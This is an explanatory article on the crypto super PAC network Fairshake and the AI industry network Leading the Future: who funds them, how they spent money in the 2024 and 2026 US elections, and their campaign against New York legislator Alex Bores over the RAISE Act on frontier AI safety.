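# Fairshake and Leading the Future: tech industry super PACs and the regulation of crypto and AI

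## What are Fairshake and Leading the Future, and who pays for them?

Fairshake and Leading the Future are two networks of political committees through which technology companies and their investors spend money on US elections. Fairshake started in March 2023 and works for the cryptocurrency industry. It spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections and another $154.5 million on the 2026 midterms, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to work for the artificial intelligence industry, and had spent $37.6 million on federal races by early December 2026. Each network wants Congress to pass light federal rules for its industry, and each backs candidates in both parties. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have given tens of millions of dollars to both networks.

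### Super PACs and dark-money groups

Most of the committees in the two networks are super PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but it may not give money to a candidate or coordinate with a campaign. In election law, this kind of spending, for example on an advertisement or mailing produced without the involvement of the candidate's staff, is called an independent expenditure.

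Two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates, reasoning that such spending does not corrupt anyone. Two months later, in *SpeechNow*, a federal appeals court in Washington concluded that donations to groups that only spend independently cannot corrupt either, and struck down the cap on them. Torres-Spelliscy's *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections* traces the super PAC to *SpeechNow* and notes that the main remaining restriction on donors is that they may not be foreign nationals. Corporations still may not give their own funds to federal candidates. Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, therefore cannot donate to a senator's campaign, but it can give Fairshake $50 million to spend on that senator's race.

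All of this depends on the spending actually being independent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger and better-enforced rules on independence, though the center, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter election law, would prefer to overturn the 2010 framework altogether.

Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, but dark-money groups do not have to. Most of these groups are nonprofits that tax law classifies as 501(c)(4)s. According to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, they can keep their donors secret and do not have to publish how much they have raised or spent until they file an annual tax return. Election work cannot make up the majority of what they do. If they buy advertisements in a federal race or donate to a super PAC, that payment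 becomes public, but the names of the people who supplied the money usually do not.

### How the networks are built

Each network has a lead super PAC, which collects most of the money, and separate arms for Republican and Democratic races. The table shows how much each committee spent on candidates in the 2026 cycle. The crypto figures run through November 11, 2026 and come from PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?*. The AI figures run to early December and come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database that the writer Molly White maintains.

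| Network | Committee | Role | Spent on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Fairshake | Lead super PAC | $19.4 million |
| Fairshake | Defend American Jobs | Republican arm | $105.0 million |
| Fairshake | Protect Progress | Democratic arm | $30.3 million |
| Leading the Future | Leading the Future | Lead super PAC, funds the arms | None listed |
| Leading the Future | Think Big | Democratic arm | $18.7 million |
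| Leading the Future | American Mission | Republican arm | $16.3 million |
| Leading the Future | Building the Future | Pro-data-center arm, active from October 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Leading the Future | Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Not disclosed |

The split by party lets the same donors support Republicans in one state and Democrats in another without the same committee's name appearing on both sets of advertisements. None of the four party arms has "crypto" or "AI" in its name.

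Leading the Future's founders copied this design openly. In their launch announcement, quoted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025), they promised to combine federal and state super PACs with 501(c)(4) groups, as Fairshake's founders had done. Josh Vlasto, one of the two people who run Leading the Future, has also been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023. He was previously press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, is a Republican who ran digital operations for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads the consulting firm Targeted Victory.

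Chris Lehane, a political strategist who helped launch Fairshake, is a less visible link between the two groups. He later became chief global affairs officer at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Lehane and Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, held talks before Leading the Future launched. Lehane also advised Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on political giving. Brockman and his wife Anna then became Leading the Future's largest donors after Andreessen and Horowitz.

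### Who gave the money

Fairshake reported $260 million in receipts to the FEC between January 2023 and December 2024. Five donors supplied nearly nine-tenths of it:

- Coinbase gave $93.5 million.
- Ripple, a crypto payments company, gave $45 million.
- Andreessen and Horowitz gave $33.5 million each.
- Jump Trading, a trading firm with a large crypto business, gave $25 million.

The donors kept giving after the 2024 election. Fairshake carried $64 million into the next cycle and had raised another $129 million by January 2026, as White reported. By August 2026, Coinbase had given about $52.5 million for the midterm cycle, Ripple $48 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz a combined $23.8 million. These three sources supplied almost all of Fairshake's new money.

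Published figures for Fairshake's 2024 spending differ. Torres-Spelliscy puts it at close to $200 million, while the usual figure for what Fairshake and its affiliates spent supporting crypto-friendly candidates is about $133 million. Torres-Spelliscy gives no breakdown, but the higher figure probably includes money that the network raised or moved between committees. The lower figure is a better measure of what the network spent to reach voters.

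Leading the Future has even fewer donors. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.1 million in contributions to the lead committee from four sources between August 15 and December 31, 2025. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million in August, Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each in September, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz added $25 million in February 2026, bringing the total to $75.1 million, which Citation Needed still listed as the total in December. Ron Conway, an early investor in many Silicon Valley companies, gave $500,000 to the network's Democratic arm through the investment firm SV Angel.

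Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, appears as a backer in nearly every account of the launch. But the gifts just listed add up to the lead committee's entire $75.1 million, so none of it was a gift from him. He may have given to an affiliate or the nonprofit, or promised money that never arrived.

The largest gifts can also be classed as either corporate or individual. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million in August 2025, and the committee attributed half of it to each founder, as the rules for partnerships require. So Transformer's *Leading the Future*, a page in a campaign finance tracker, lists Andreessen and Horowitz as individual donors of $25 million each. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts the same $50 million as corporate money, and so finds that two-thirds of Leading the Future's funds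 came from corporations.

### What was promised and what arrived

Published totals for Leading the Future are often much larger than $75.1 million. Coverage of its launch in August 2025 gave a figure of $100 million. In early 2026 the committee told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that it and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in hand. Other accounts say the network has received more than $140 million.

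The filings account for only part of the $125 million. By the end of 2025 the lead committee had taken in $50.1 million, and outside gifts to its two party arms added well under $1 million. Nonprofit money could make up some of the difference, since Build American AI does not publish its donors. But the committee's own figures make it doubtful that all $125 million had arrived. The network would have had to spend $55 million by the end of the year to be left with $70 million. The lead committee paid out only $11 million, including $10 million it transferred to its party arms in mid-December. Either the nonprofits spent more than $40 million in a few months, or the $125 million included pledges that had not yet been paid.

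Promises seem the more likely explanation. Andreessen and Horowitz's second $25 million arrived only in February. Brockman's second $25 million was also outstanding, and *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he had told OpenAI staff there were no plans to give it. The best figure for money that demonstrably reached the network's super PACs is about $75.9 million. Citation Needed's combined total is slightly higher, at $80.8 million, but it appears to count a $5 million transfer from the lead committee to Think Big as a new donation. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*, which lists transfers separately, reports that Think Big itself raised only $500,000 through March 2026.

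The Campaign Legal Center's still larger figure, $180 million, counts money from AI companies and executives on all sides of the regulation debate. That includes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose money went to Leading the Future's opponents.

### What they want

Fairshake's donors wanted Congress to write new rules for crypto because they disliked how regulators were applying the existing ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock and bond markets, had sued Ripple in 2020 and Coinbase in 2023, alleging that they were selling or trading unregistered securities. Brad Garlinghouse, Ripple's chief executive, said after the 2024 election that Fairshake was a response to the government's "War on Crypto." The industry's main goal since then has been the Clarity Act, a bill that would move much of the oversight of crypto trading from the SEC to the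 smaller agency that regulates commodity markets. The Senate Banking Committee advanced the bill on May 14, 2026. The Nation describes both the crypto and AI industries as pushing for "light-touch" frameworks. For crypto, that means a federal law that gives companies legal certainty on terms they find acceptable.

Leading the Future also wants federal law, mainly to override state laws on AI. Its central demand is a single national framework that would do this, which lawyers call preemption. At the launch, Vlasto and Moffatt said that their opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation" and to slow the deployment of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). In its press release, the network also warned about policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority." McCune made the same case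 for Andreessen Horowitz, saying that without the right policies, "we risk ceding the future of AI."

The patchwork argument has some merit. A developer generally releases one model to the whole country, so a demanding law in one large state can end up governing the product everywhere, and a small company will find it harder than OpenAI to comply with many different sets of rules. How persuasive the argument is depends on what Congress would replace the state laws with. People who favor one strong national standard and people who favor almost no regulation can both say they oppose a patchwork. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, with the support of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The moratorium would have restricted the states without creating federal safety rules, and the Senate removed it after objections from both parties.

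The argument about China depends on how much a given law would slow American developers. A licensing system that delayed every new model by a year might matter a great deal in a race with Chinese companies, but a requirement to publish a safety plan would delay developers far less. Leading the Future did not draw this distinction in its launch statements, although its first target, the New York legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored a law requiring developers to publish safety plans.

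### Are these groups part of the "tech right"?

Since 2024, many commentators have used the term "tech right" for the Silicon Valley founders and investors who moved toward the Republican Party, partly because they objected to regulation under President Biden. Andreessen and Horowitz are common examples. The label fits some of the donors well but the two networks less well.

The donors' other gifts are the best evidence for it. By August 2026, Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, White's database of federal contributions from the crypto and AI industries, showed $183.3 million going to Donald Trump for the 2026 cycle, more than the same industries had given to Fairshake or to Leading the Future. Most of this was crypto money. The AI-only version of the database attributed $42 million to the AI industry in July, and that industry gave more to Leading the Future than to Trump. Andreessen and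 Brockman have each funded both Trump and the AI network.

Fairshake's spending also leans Republican. In 2024 it spent nearly twice as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats. In the 2026 cycle its Republican arm outspent its Democratic arm by more than three to one, though about $55 million of the network's money went into the Ohio Senate race against the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

Leading the Future's record is more mixed. Half of its spending supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent opposed Bores in a Democratic primary, where the likely beneficiary was another Democrat. The lead committee also funded its party arms equally at first, giving each $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026.

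Some of the people involved are not on the right. Conway, a major Democratic donor, gave $500,000 to Fairshake but broke with it in 2024, furious that it had bought $12 million of advertisements for Brown's Republican challenger. Moore recounts that Fairshake bought them just before Conway was due to meet Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, about crypto legislation. A year later Conway again joined Andreessen and Horowitz, this time to fund Leading the Future.

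Trump's staff did not regard the AI network as an ally either. In October 2025 NBC News reported that the White House was unhappy about the industry's donations to Leading the Future, which was prepared to help Democrats and had a former Schumer aide as one of its leaders. The two sides disagreed little about policy, and press reports at the launch had described the network's position as close to that of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. The White House seems to have minded that people who agreed with it on AI, some of whom had given to Trump, were now paying to elect Democrats.

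In March 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced a rival group, the Innovation Council, with a promised $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. Sacks welcomed it. Almost three months later, Transformer searched federal and state records and found no sign that the group had spent anything. A spokesperson said earlier reports about its spending remained accurate.

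## How did Fairshake use its money, and did it work?

Fairshake puts most of its money into a few expensive races and spreads the rest over dozens of easy ones. The expensive races show legislators that they might lose elections if they oppose the crypto industry, while the easy ones earn goodwill in both parties and keep the network's win rate high. In 2024 this seemed to work very well. The network got the results it wanted in the races where it spent the most, and Congress passed a major crypto law the following year. The 2026 results were much worse. The industry's main bill failed a Senate vote in September, and two months later Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had done the most for Fairshake's reputation, was elected to the Senate again.

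### The method

Fairshake raises its money long before elections. By December 2023, eleven months before the election, the network had announced a total of $78 million, according to FactCheck.org's *Fairshake* (2024). It went into 2026 with $193 million. A fund that large can affect legislators before the network spends any of it, because they can look up the balance before voting on crypto. Fairshake's donors also gave to the parties' own election funds. Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024) lists $500,000 from Coinbase to each of four large party super PACs, two Republican and two Democratic.

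The network then spends heavily against a few critics it has a chance of beating. In early 2024 it opposed Katie Porter, a Democratic representative running for the Senate in California, reportedly because it saw her as a potential ally of Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of crypto in the Senate. Warren was also up for re-election in Massachusetts that year, but Fairshake largely stayed out of her race. *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026) suggests that Fairshake expected her to win and did not want to look weak.

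Many of the candidates the industry backs would probably win without help. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024. According to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and 32 were incumbents. White says the super PACs follow the same "back the winners" strategy, spending small sums that reward loyalty and raise their win rate.

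The advertisements seldom mention crypto, because few voters choose a senator based on the regulation of digital tokens. The committees instead buy messages about a candidate's character or better-known issues, a strategy Fortune (2026) called "coy" in its coverage of the Illinois primaries. Politicians know who is paying for the advertisements and why, though voters may not.

After elections, the network advertises its success. When Brown lost in 2024, Fairshake said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career." Fairshake also claimed a 91 percent win rate for that year. If members of Congress believe such statements, the network can influence how they vote even if it spends nothing in their races.

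### The 2024 races

The network spent about $70 million on four Senate contests, more than half of its total for the 2024 cycle. Its side won all four, but each result has other plausible explanations.

Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Porter, who came third in the California primary with 15 percent, about 16 points behind second place. Fortune (2024) suggested after the primary that Armstrong might have been right when he told a panel in September 2023 that "money moves the needle," but Adam Schiff's strategy probably explains more of that gap than Fairshake's advertisements do. California's primary sends the top two finishers to the general election regardless of party. Schiff, the leading Democrat, had far more money than Porter and used some of it to raise the profile of the Republican Steve Garvey, who finished second.

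In Ohio the network spent about $40 million supporting Bernie Moreno, the Republican who beat Brown. Brown lost by less than four points, so the advertising could have decided the race. But Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day. Brown ran well ahead of the Democratic presidential candidate and still lost, as often happens to senators whose state has moved toward the other party.

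The network also spent about $10 million each on two Democrats in states that Trump won, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. Gallego won by more than two points over Kari Lake, who had already lost a race for governor. Michigan is the contest where the money is most likely to have changed the result, because Slotkin won by only about a third of a point, though many other things could also have decided a race that close. Her opponent, Mike Rogers, had wanted the industry's support and complained that "the price to go from an 'F' to an 'A' is $3 million," referring to Stand With Crypto's grades for politicians.

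### What followed in Congress

The House held its first major vote on crypto in May 2024, before most of this spending. The bill, FIT21, was a forerunner of the Clarity Act. It passed with 71 Democratic votes even though, as Blockworks' *House passes crypto market structure bill with bipartisan support* reported, the White House opposed it. It never became law.

By then Porter had lost and Fairshake's fund was public knowledge, so the threat may have influenced some Democrats. They also had a more direct incentive to vote yes. *Fairshake: Crypto Titans Use Old-School Dollars to Turn Tide in Congress* describes the vote as a simple test of which members deserved the industry's money. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, suspected that Democrats were courting that money by voting for a bill they did not expect to become law. But party leaders had also made a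 yes vote easier. Fortune (2024) reported that they decided not to press members to vote no, after Senator Schumer and other Democrats backed a smaller crypto measure the week before.

The industry's largest success came in July 2025, when Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. In the House, 102 Democrats voted for it. The Clarity Act got 78 Democratic votes. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes that as more than double the expected number.

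However, 78 Democrats is only seven more than voted for FIT21. The two bills had the same main purpose, and between the two votes Fairshake had helped defeat Brown and publicized its role. If fear of the network were moving many Democrats, the rise would probably have been larger. The Trump family's crypto businesses may have hidden some of the effect, because by 2025 they had made the issue more awkward for Democrats.

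Ferguson and colleagues also found that, among House Democrats, each additional $1,000 from crypto interests was associated with a 0.2 percent increase in a member's odds of voting for the GENIUS Act. Because the effect compounds, an extra $100,000 would raise the odds by about 22 percent, enough to move a member from a 50 percent chance of voting yes to about 55 percent. More conservative Democrats and those from richer districts were also more likely to vote yes.

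This is the most systematic evidence available, but it does not show that money changed votes. Donors prefer politicians who already agree with them, which would produce the same correlation. The researchers' earlier study of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms handles this problem better because it followed Democrats who had voted for the law and later voted to weaken it. Each extra $100,000 in contributions was associated with 13.9 percent higher odds of voting to weaken the rules.

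The crypto study also describes its money variable as contributions that legislators received, but Fairshake's main tool is advertising that it buys itself, and its threats may work without any spending. The study also found that a member's margin of victory made no difference. This counts slightly against the idea that fear drove the votes, because members in close seats should have the most to fear from a general-election attack. Members in safe seats might still have worried about their primaries.

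The theory faced a harder test in the Senate, where a motion to take up the Clarity Act failed 49 to 50 on September 15, 2026. It needed 60 votes. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported that all Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. According to Davis-Diver's *The Big Crypto Whiff* (2026), one of the four, Thom Tillis, changed his vote to no for procedural reasons, and the other three were worried about lending by community banks. The industry had regularly threatened a repeat of what happened to Brown in Ohio, but Jon Ossoff, who was up for re-election in Georgia that fall, did not vote for the motion. Neither did Slotkin and Gallego, whom Fairshake had spent some $20 million to help elect.

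The Clarity Act's content partly explains why it fared differently from the GENIUS Act. Banks had not fought hard against the GENIUS Act, partly because it appeared to stop stablecoins from paying interest and competing with deposits. They had more reason to resist the Clarity Act. Democrats also wanted ethics rules that would cover Trump's crypto interests, and White reports in *Issue 107* that Republicans offered only a provision that would expire when he left office. Cynthia Lummis, the Republican who chairs the Senate's digital assets subcommittee, accused Democrats of voting against protections for customers' funds.

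The defeat was procedural, so the bill was still pending in October (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). It had not passed by mid-November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). If the Senate does not act by early January, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

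### Counting the 2026 results

After the midterms, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it spent in. White grouped the races by how close they were and reached a very different conclusion.

| Measure | Result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's count of all races | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
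| Competitive races | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general elections | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Share of $154.5 million spent on winning sides | about $77 million | about 50% |

White's two main categories total 84 wins in 92 races, or 91 percent, so there is almost no dispute about who won. The small gap could come from races not yet called or from different ways of counting a primary and a general election for the same seat.

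The rates differ because Fairshake counts every race equally. A safe incumbent who received a few hundred thousand dollars counts as one win, and the Ohio Senate race counts as one loss, even though the network spent more than a third of its money there. Fairshake's candidate was expected to win four in five of the races White counted, so the 92 percent figure mostly measures how well Fairshake picks favorites. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, found a similar drop among House candidates. Of the six on whom Fairshake spent at least $1 million, three had won by the day after the election.

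The 56 percent figure also has limits. It covers only 18 races, so chance alone could move it a long way in either direction. A win rate is also a poor measure of advertising's effect. A network that added two points to the vote of every candidate it backed would be very powerful, but it could still lose most of its races in a bad year. White's figures show that Fairshake's claimed success rate is misleading, but they don't show how many votes the money moved.

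The network did best in primaries, where turnout is lower and voters cannot rely on party labels. Crypto super PACs together spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million went to the winning side. In Texas, for example, Fairshake spent about $6.5 million to help one sitting Democrat, Christian Menefee, defeat another, Al Green.

### Illinois and Ohio

Illinois was the main exception. In the March 2026 Democratic primary for the Senate, Fairshake spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who won the nomination and then the seat. It spent another $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state representative running for the U.S. House who had supported state legislation regulating AI and crypto. Ford also won. White reports in *Issue 103* that these two races accounted for 90 percent of the crypto PACs' spending in the state. At least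 three House candidates backed by Fairshake won that day, so counting races alone would make Illinois look like a success.

Some voters may have reacted against the spending, which became an issue in the primaries. Fairshake may also have picked a strong opponent in Stratton. Governor JB Pritzker endorsed her within a day of her entering the race and gave at least $5 million to a super PAC supporting her (DL News, 2026).

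The Ohio loss was much larger. Brown ran against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, in the special election for the seat JD Vance left to become vice president. Published figures for crypto spending on the race range from $55 million to $64 million. The lower figure covers Fairshake's network, and the higher one covers all crypto super PACs. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) divides the higher total into more than $40 million supporting Husted and $24 million opposing Brown. White's figures support this reading, because Fairshake's three losses in competitive general elections cost $58.6 million together, so it must have spent less than that in Ohio. The network's overall total is also consistent with Grigera Naón's breakdown, which comes to about $154 million: roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats, $36 million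 opposing Democrats and more than $13 million opposing an independent in Nebraska.

Brown won decisively, even though the industry had spent at least $15 million more than in 2024, when he lost. He most likely won because the national mood had changed. Trump was not on the ballot, and Democrats flipped Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas the same night. The change in mood is a fair defense of Fairshake's 2026 loss, but it also weakens the network's claim to have beaten Brown in 2024, when the political environment in Ohio favored Republicans.

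Fairshake could claim one win in Nebraska, where it spent about $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who lost to the Republican senator Pete Ricketts. Ricketts had voted for the Clarity Act, and the network wanted to keep him on the Senate Banking Committee. It was hardly punishing a critic, since Osborn had spoken positively of crypto.

### Donors who left for pro-Trump groups

Some crypto executives had never liked Fairshake's support for Democrats. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, the founders of the crypto exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake about $5 million in 2024. By early 2026 they had given it nothing for the midterms. They had instead put more than $21 million into a new super PAC, the Digital Freedom Fund, which promised to help Trump make the United States the "crypto capital of the world." The exchange Kraken also switched, giving the new group $1 million.

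Two other groups appeared around the same time. The Fellowship PAC said in September 2025 that it had $100 million in commitments, but its first filing showed no receipts. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $11 million, according to Americans for Financial Reform. First Principles Digital, a Republican-only super PAC linked to Lummis, backed Rogers in his second run for the Senate in Michigan. Two years earlier, Fairshake had spent $10 million to help Slotkin beat him.

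These groups remained small compared with Fairshake. All crypto super PACs together spent about $170 million on the midterms, of which roughly $15 million came from groups outside Fairshake's network. They also did badly in the close Senate races. Rogers lost again in Michigan, and the Digital Freedom Fund backed losing Republicans in Iowa and Texas.

Their approach also conflicts with the industry's need for Democratic support to pass any bill that requires 60 votes in the Senate. The industry's support for Democrats can be uncertain. Crypto PACs helped elect Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat, to the House in 2024, then spent more than $200,000 in 2026 to oppose him and support his Republican challenger. Figures won anyway, in a district redrawn to favor Republicans.

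## Why did Leading the Future target Alex Bores, and how did its candidates fare?

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most advanced AI models, and was running for Congress. The network spent about $8.2 million against him in a Manhattan primary in June 2026, and he lost by four points. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law, and groups that favor AI regulation had spent more than twice as much to help Bores. In most other races, the network spent modest sums supporting likely winners. In the close general election where it spent the most, in South Carolina, its candidate lost.

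### What the RAISE Act requires

The act covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires these companies to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

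Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The largest developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state attorney general can sue companies that break these rules, but private citizens cannot.

The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the maximum fines were ten times higher. By then, Bores had dropped a requirement for outside safety audits, which he said the industry refused to accept.

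Governor Kathy Hochul still objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also points to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators promised to amend it, so the text she signed still had the old thresholds, as the National Law Review explains. Many accounts of the "signed" law describe the amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026.

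| | Passed in June 2025, signed in December | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the largest developers | Computing costs | Revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

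The amendments also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### The case against Bores

Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who run Leading the Future, announced on November 17, 2025, that they would target Bores, a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In a statement carried in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), they called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China. Bores replied that he had a master's degree in computer science and nearly a decade of experience in the industry. He said his opponents were "telling on themselves" if they were scared of "people who understand their business regulating their business."

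Leading the Future's objection was more plausible against the bill as it stood that November. A company facing a $30 million fine for releasing a model with an "unreasonable" risk would have had to guess how a court would read that word. The amendments removed this problem and most of the conflict with other states' laws, so the final law adds very little to a patchwork of state rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California now require identical safety plans and transparency reports. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours against California's 15 days, and charges large developers a fee. But it may let companies meet its reporting rule by following an equivalent federal one.

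The network had spent $1.95 million opposing Bores by early March 2026. About three-quarters of its spending against him came later, even though the weaker version of the law was already settled by then.

This suggests that the network cared more about Bores's career and what other politicians would learn from it than about the text of the law. Bores had entered the race in October 2025 to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary would effectively decide the election. His platform for Congress went further than the RAISE Act and included independent safety testing of powerful models. Molly White doubted that one junior member could do much to shape federal law. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she said the super PACs were mainly "sending a message to other candidates."

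### The pledge and the ads

TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* says Vlasto and Moffatt promised a "multibillion-dollar effort" to defeat him. This is almost certainly a mistake for "multimillion-dollar," since the whole network had announced only about $100 million. Bores (2026), in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, recalls that the group first pledged "millions" and three weeks later raised that to at least $10 million. The group spent less than it had promised.

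The network attacked the law in its early ads, one of which warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." Bores had expected the group to avoid the subject because he thought its ads would have little to do with policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

His prediction soon came true. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* reported that the network spent $1 million on an ad about his past work at Palantir, calling him a hypocrite for now wanting limits on AI. Bores had worked there for four years and says he quit over its contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The attack was odd because Palantir's co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, reportedly backs Leading the Future. But it suited a Manhattan Democratic primary, where voters were more likely to dislike immigration raids than state AI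 laws. In January Bores sent the group a cease-and-desist letter alleging that one of its ads contained false statements, but the group did not back down.

By June, the network was claiming that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. Vlasto meant Anthropic, which helped fund the groups supporting Bores. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during a televised debate were about Bores. Two supported him, and in one of those a robotic voice played the super PAC sent to destroy him.

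Bores used the attacks to raise money. Hours after Leading the Future announced that it would target him, he asked for donations from anyone who did not want "Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy." His campaign raised $2.2 million in 2025. A week before the vote, he wrote that the group's spending was "in its way, a credential."

### The money and the result

Lasher won on June 23, 2026 with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came a distant third. Published totals for the AI money in the race vary because some include only the two main networks, Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival Public First, while others cover every AI-focused super PAC.

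| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $8.15 million | Leading the Future's network, against Bores |
| $19.26 million | All pro-safety super PACs, for Bores |
| $27.41 million | Both of the above |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, for and against Bores |

The first three figures come from the newsletter AInauten's summary of Federal Election Commission data, and the last comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Together they imply that Public First's network spent about $13 million and that other groups supplied the remaining $6 million. One of these groups was You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Public First's share at about $15 million, which is too high to fit Sledge's total.

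Leading the Future said in a statement to The New Republic for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war and put $21 million behind Bores. The dates contradict the first claim. Leading the Future announced its campaign in November 2025, and as late as March 2026 it had spent more than three times as much against Bores as Public First's network had spent for him.

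Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores. By early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had counted $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was paying for the attack ads.

### Did the ads defeat him?

City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) listed OpenAI among the night's winners, and Leading the Future got the defeat of Bores it had paid for. But it gained little in policy. Lasher, who won, also supports a moratorium on building data centers, and he told AI companies in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future had not endorsed anyone in the race. Schlossberg, the other leading candidate, had criticized the RAISE Act as "watered down."

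Bores's supporters argue that the attacks backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Kelsey Piper made a similar argument the day before the vote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026), and concluded that the crypto industry's strategy does not work for AI.

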